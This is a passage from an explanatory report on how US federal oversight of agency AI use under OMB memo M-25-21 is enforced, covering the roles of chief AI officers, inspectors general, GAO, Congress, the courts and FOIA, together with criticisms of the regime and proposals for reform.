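| Chief AI Officer | Reclassify a use as high-impact, refuse or revoke waivers | Works for the agency and must also promote AI |
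| OMB | Demand records, review compliance, rewrite the memo | Does not have to publish its reviews or act on them |
| Inspector general | Read the agency's records and publish findings | Can only recommend changes |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Audit agencies for Congress and sue for records | Can only recommend changes, and agencies sometimes refuse to cooperate |
| Congress | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas, cut funding, pass laws | Usually needs a majority |
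| Courts | Set aside unlawful decisions | Need a plaintiff with a personal injury and a law other than the memo |
| Journalists and advocacy groups | Request records and sue if an agency withholds them | Can expose a problem but not correct it |

### Chief AI officers and OMB

The CAIO has the most direct control. Vought makes the CAIO responsible for overseeing compliance, but enforcing the requirements can mean blocking a project that the agency's leaders want. CAIOs also differ in how much support they have. According to Langevin, some are career officials with their own staff, while others are acting officials or also hold an unrelated job.

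The waiver clause in DHS's new AI directive means that enforcement can depend on one official, the chief AI officer (CAIO). The directive still bans improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals", Wilkinson reports. In September 2026, the month the directive took effect, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would enable it to monitor a million people and identify potential crime and fraud in advance. ICE said it would check the contractor's use of AI against the directive, but the CAIO could waive the ban if the check found a conflict.

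Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the CAIO can grant such a waiver indefinitely, without telling Congress or the public and without independent review by the department's privacy and civil rights staff. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and governmentwide policy, but Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, called the waiver clause "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through" because a capable CAIO could write a justification for almost anything.

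OMB can ask an agency to show how it applied the minimum practices, either during "periodic accountability reviews" or at other times. The memo does not set a schedule for these reviews or specify what happens to an agency that fails one. OMB also chairs a council of CAIOs that shares templates and coordinates their work. The council cannot discipline an agency, and it ends in April 2030 unless OMB extends it.

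OMB has a conflict similar to the CAIO's because it is also pressing agencies to adopt AI faster. It has not always met its own obligations. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that, as of May 2024, OMB had not given agencies the template for compliance plans that the AI in Government Act requires. Vought later promised one in his memo.

### Inspectors general

An inspector general works inside an agency but reports to both its head and Congress, and has a broad legal right to see the agency's records. In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency had not finished its AI strategy, adopted a generative AI policy or set up a process for identifying high-impact uses, FedScoop reports. The agency also had not convened its AI governance board, although M-25-21 required one by July 2025.

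The inspector general also disagreed with SBA managers about whether a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans was high-impact. The inspector general believed it was, but managers said it was not, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. SBA's inventory did not list the pilot, which FedScoop links to a $300,000 contract with Palantir from January 2026.

Fraud detection is on the memo's list of presumed uses. To exclude the pilot, SBA would need a sound argument that the flags are not a principal basis for what it does next. If SBA relied on the pilot exemption instead, its CAIO would have to certify the pilot.

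SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses. Managers said they had spent the past year on computer infrastructure that SBA would need before adopting more advanced tools. Although this is a fair reason for delaying the tools, it is a weak reason for not convening a board. Accepting the recommendations does not determine how SBA will classify the pilot, and the inspector general cannot reclassify it.

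Another report that month found that the Internal Revenue Service had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*).

The DHS inspector general's 2025 audit found that DHS had documented 13 AI uses at least a year late and had no plan for carrying out its AI strategy, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. The privacy office did not track its reviews effectively, the civil rights office had no formal method for assessing AI, and both were short of resources. DHS relied on suppliers' assessments of their own products when approving commercial generative AI tools. The inspector general warned that without better governance, the department's AI was more likely to "infringe upon the safety and rights of the American people", as quoted in Biometric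 Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*.

The audit called for better-resourced oversight offices, but in March 2025 DHS moved to eliminate nearly all the jobs in its civil rights office.

In January 2025, President Trump removed about 17 inspectors general, including the SBA's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In September, a federal judge ruled that the removals were unlawful but did not reinstate the eight who had sued. The SBA findings show that these offices still publish criticism, though the removals give inspectors general a reason to be cautious.

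### The Government Accountability Office

GAO, which is outside the executive branch, published its latest AI audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, on October 14, 2026. The audit covers the Defense Department, which had reported 378 AI uses as of February. GAO found that the department's office overseeing responsible AI had trouble coordinating with the rest of the department and meeting its staffing needs. GAO also recommended that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations, acknowledging that recommendations alone had not been enough.

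Agencies can also obstruct an audit. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) describes an 18-month review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The review examined access to data at six agencies by teams from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting group. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer GAO's requests. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration argued that GAO could not audit it at the request of a committee's senior minority-party member. The other three agencies gave incomplete answers, citing pending lawsuits or the nature of the information.

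GAO replied that it had clear authority to obtain the records. The audit did not concern AI, but an agency could resist an AI audit in the same way. GAO can sue for records, but a suit takes time. The president or OMB's director can also block a suit over some records by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair government operations.

Even a statutory duty may have little effect if nobody enforces it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (May 2026) found that SBA had not consistently reported its AI uses. According to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, SBA published no inventory from 2021 through 2024. Its first inventory, in March 2026, listed seven uses.

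The number of AI uses to audit is growing quickly. Reported uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025).

An audit can bring improvements when an agency cooperates. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) checked a DHS cybersecurity tool that detects personal information to keep staff from sharing it unnecessarily. DHS had fully applied four of 11 good practices, partly applied five and not applied two. By the end of January 2025, less than a year later, it had carried out all eight of GAO's recommendations. It now measures how often the tool is wrong, documents where its data came from and has a plan for monitoring it. But this was only one tool, and DHS had agreed with every recommendation.

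Agencies acted more slowly on GAO's broader review of December 2023. Only ten of 23 agencies had met all the AI requirements that applied to them. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and most were still open in status notes from 2024. Agencies may have acted on some since.

### Congress

Unlike auditors, Congress can issue subpoenas, withhold money and change the law. It normally needs a majority to do so, and members of the president's party may not want to embarrass an administration they support. Those who requested the audit that six agencies resisted included several ranking members and five other Democrats, who cannot issue subpoenas by themselves.

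Both parties responded to SBA's reporting failures. In May 2026, FedScoop reports, the House Small Business Committee unanimously approved H.R. 8881, which would require SBA to report to Congress every year on its use of AI. H.R. 8664, as introduced, would require SBA to follow GAO's recommendations and to submit a plan within 45 days for disclosing its AI uses. Committee approval is an early step, since a bill must pass both chambers. These bills concern disclosure by one small agency and would not make the seven minimum practices law.

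### Why individuals can rarely sue on the memo

According to a footnote in M-25-21, the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so the woman in the homeless shelter could not simply ask a judge to make the benefits agency provide "suitable" human oversight. Executive orders usually have a similar disclaimer, and courts generally treat such documents as instructions for managing the executive branch.

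OMB also states in the same footnote that it wants the rest of the memo to stay in force, including each of the other minimum practices, if a court blocks one part.

The Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge unlawful agency decisions, offers some indirect routes:

- **Challenge the decision itself.** After using the agency's appeals process, the woman could argue that stopping her payment was arbitrary because the agency relied on a flag it had never tested. The lack of an impact assessment would help her case as evidence. If she won, the court would probably send her claim back for a new decision, and the agency could keep using the tool on others.
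- **Hold the agency to its own rules.** Since *Accardi v. Shaughnessy*, a 1954 deportation case, courts have sometimes set aside decisions made in breach of an agency's own procedures. This works best with formal regulations that protect individuals. It is much harder with an OMB memo that disclaims any rights.
- **Force the agency to do something it has failed to do.** The Supreme Court held in 2004 that this route covers only specific actions that the law requires. Publishing an inventory might qualify, because a statute requires it. Providing "suitable" oversight probably would not.

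Plaintiffs also need standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own. In 2017, a federal appeals court in Washington held that EPIC, a privacy organization, lacked standing to sue a presidential commission that was collecting voter data without first publishing a privacy impact assessment. The court reasoned that the E-Government Act's requirement protects individuals' privacy and does not give such a group a right to information. It ruled against EPIC again in 2019, in a case about the census. An advocacy group would probably face the same obstacle if it sued over ICE's failure to complete a separate assessment for Mobile Fortify. Someone the app had misidentified would have a better claim to standing.

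One successful case relied on older law rather than an AI policy memo. In *Velesaca v. Decker*, people detained in New York argued that ICE was denying release to almost everyone it arrested, with the help of the risk tool that no longer recommended release. They based their claims on immigration law, due process and the Administrative Procedure Act. In 2020, a federal judge ordered the local ICE office to stop that practice and consider each person individually, as the law already required.

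### What records requests can reveal

The Freedom of Information Act, unlike M-25-21, gives the public a right that courts will enforce. Anyone can request records, without showing an injury, and sue if the agency improperly withholds them. A suit by Just Futures Law, Pangea Legal Services and Mijente produced the records showing that ICE had about 42 AI tools, not the 23 it had disclosed. Mackler reports that Just Futures Law is now suing for records on ELITE and on ImmigrationOS, a platform that combines government and commercial data to help ICE choose enforcement targets.

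Records also help reporters trace how a program grew. *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026) draws on documents about a contract from six years earlier that helped build the current surveillance system. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, obtained the documents through a records request, but ICE had already awarded the new contract by the time they became public.

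Inventories are faster because agencies must publish them without waiting for a request. But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argue that DHS's inventory shows the limits of transparency law, because it gives the public too little detail to judge a system's risks. The department's inspector general also found no formal justification for the 66 uses DHS left out of its public reporting, according to EconoTimes.

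### How M-26-04 uses contracts

OMB has attached a stronger sanction to a different AI policy. Its December 2025 memo, M-26-04, carries out the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Large language models that agencies buy must follow two "unbiased AI" principles. They must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be ideologically neutral, which includes not manipulating answers "in favor of ideological dogmas".

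| | M-26-04 | M-25-21 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose conduct it aims to change | Companies that supply language models | Agencies that use AI |
| How it binds them | Terms in the contract | An instruction from OMB |
| How a breach may come to light | Agency staff report an output, or the supplier's documents reveal a problem | The CAIO, OMB or an auditor checks, or someone complains |
| What follows | The agency can end the contract for default if the supplier refuses to correct the problem | The agency must stop using the AI function |
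| Who decides | The agency, which is the customer | The agency, about itself |

OMB tells agencies to request a model's acceptable use policy, technical summaries, user guides and a way to send feedback to the supplier. Agencies should also state in the contract that the principles are "material to eligibility and payment". This wording helps justify ending the contract and could help the government sue under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly make false claims for federal money. A supplier that loses a contract for default may find it harder to win future contracts.

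An agency can cancel a supplier's contract if its chatbot gives slanted answers and the supplier refuses to correct them. M-25-21 sets no comparable penalty for the agency or its managers if they neglect their oversight duties, for example if staff approve the chatbot's answers without reading them. This difference is partly unavoidable, because an agency cannot usefully fine itself.

Agencies could still use contracts to support oversight. A contract for the fraud tool could require the supplier to provide logs, allow tests that use flags known to be wrong, and let staff reverse any output. M-25-21 only recommends that agencies consider terms on monitoring and evaluation. An agency is likely to get such terms only if it knows what it needs before it buys. In some cases, suppliers introduced AI to agencies that had not set specific requirements for it, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence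 Acquisitions* (2026).

### The criticisms and the replies

Critics object most to self-certification, in which the same agency decides whether a use is high-impact, whether its safeguards are good enough, and how much to tell the public. Mackler argues that agencies should not decide how much scrutiny their own systems receive. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls it a fallacy for DHS to avoid the high-impact label by pointing to a person who reviews the output. One reply is that agencies know their own programs best and that an outside body would slow even harmless uses. That is persuasive for a document search tool, but less so when an agency exempts a tool that helps officers find people to arrest.

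The lack of a penalty matters less if agencies obey the duty to stop using non-compliant AI, and some did. The Department of Veterans Affairs took four uses out of service around the April 2026 deadline, but the Environmental Protection Agency had a deployed system that did not yet meet every requirement. The duty seems to work mainly where an agency's leaders already intend to comply.

Critics also worry that the next president could repeal the rules. Executive Order 14110, which included more than 100 requirements for agencies by GAO's count, lasted less than 15 months, and M-24-10 lasted just over a year. Supporters can reply that most of M-24-10's structure survived a change of party, which suggests that both administrations found it useful. That argument is strong for impact assessments, inventories and CAIOs, but weaker for protections for people outside government, since the individual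 notices and the duty to consult affected communities were dropped.

Langevin's main concern is uneven resources. For example, the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, was still developing its procedures for granting waivers. The problem predates M-25-21. An earlier study that Langevin cites could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions required by the main federal AI instruments. Defenders of flexibility note that a hospital and a benefits office face different risks. Langevin agrees that their risk assessments should differ, but argues that agencies still need a consistent process for applying the practices and granting waivers.

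### Proposals for stronger enforcement

Writing the minimum practices into statute would prevent a later memo from repealing them. Congress has considered related bills. In 2024, a Senate committee approved the PREPARED for AI Act, which would have required agencies to classify AI by risk and banned some uses. A House committee approved the Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act, which would have required public documentation for high-risk systems. Neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

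A statute could also lock in details that soon become outdated. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring human review, notice and testing in general terms and leaving the methods to OMB. But SBA's missing inventories show that a statutory duty is not enough without a consequence for violating it. Congress could bar spending on a high-impact system until the agency completes its impact assessment, or let people sue when they do not receive a required notice. The spending bar would be simpler to apply, while a right to sue would help individuals more but lead to more litigation.

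Mackler proposes independent audits, which need not involve a large new agency. The 2025 inventories listed 445 high-impact uses. Suppose auditors chose 45 of them at random each year and spent 80 hours on each, enough to read the file and run a small test of the reviewers:

- 45 audits × 80 hours = 3,600 hours a year
- 3,600 ÷ 1,800 working hours per auditor = 2 full-time auditors

Each system would have about a 10 percent chance of an audit in a given year and a 41 percent chance of at least one in five years (1 − 0.9⁵). The auditors should also sample uses that agencies classify as not high-impact, because otherwise an agency could escape an audit by reclassifying a system. The auditors would need a guaranteed right to see the records, since GAO's recent experience shows that a dispute over access can delay an audit for months.

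The easiest reform would be for agencies to publish their reasons for every exemption. M-25-21 does not yet require this for pilot certifications or for uses that an agency marks "not high-impact". A few sentences on each exemption would let outsiders challenge the reasoning, and agencies could leave out details that would help people evade a system. OMB could require this in its inventory instructions without waiting for Congress.

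### State laws and the December 2025 order

State rules are another possible safeguard. State agencies run Medicaid, food stamps and unemployment insurance, and M-25-21 does not cover those agencies' own AI. Since 2024, for example, Connecticut has required its agencies to assess an AI system's impact before using it.

A December 2025 executive order tries to discourage state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and tied some federal broadband money to states' AI policies. According to Mackler, no comprehensive federal law exists to replace the state rules.

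The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. It directed officials to propose a federal law that would override many state AI laws, but not rules on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. Connecticut's rule for its agencies therefore seems fairly safe from the proposed law. The exclusion does not expressly apply to the lawsuits or the funding conditions, so a state with broader AI laws could still come under pressure. State laws on private companies, such as a duty to explain an automated hiring decision, are more exposed.
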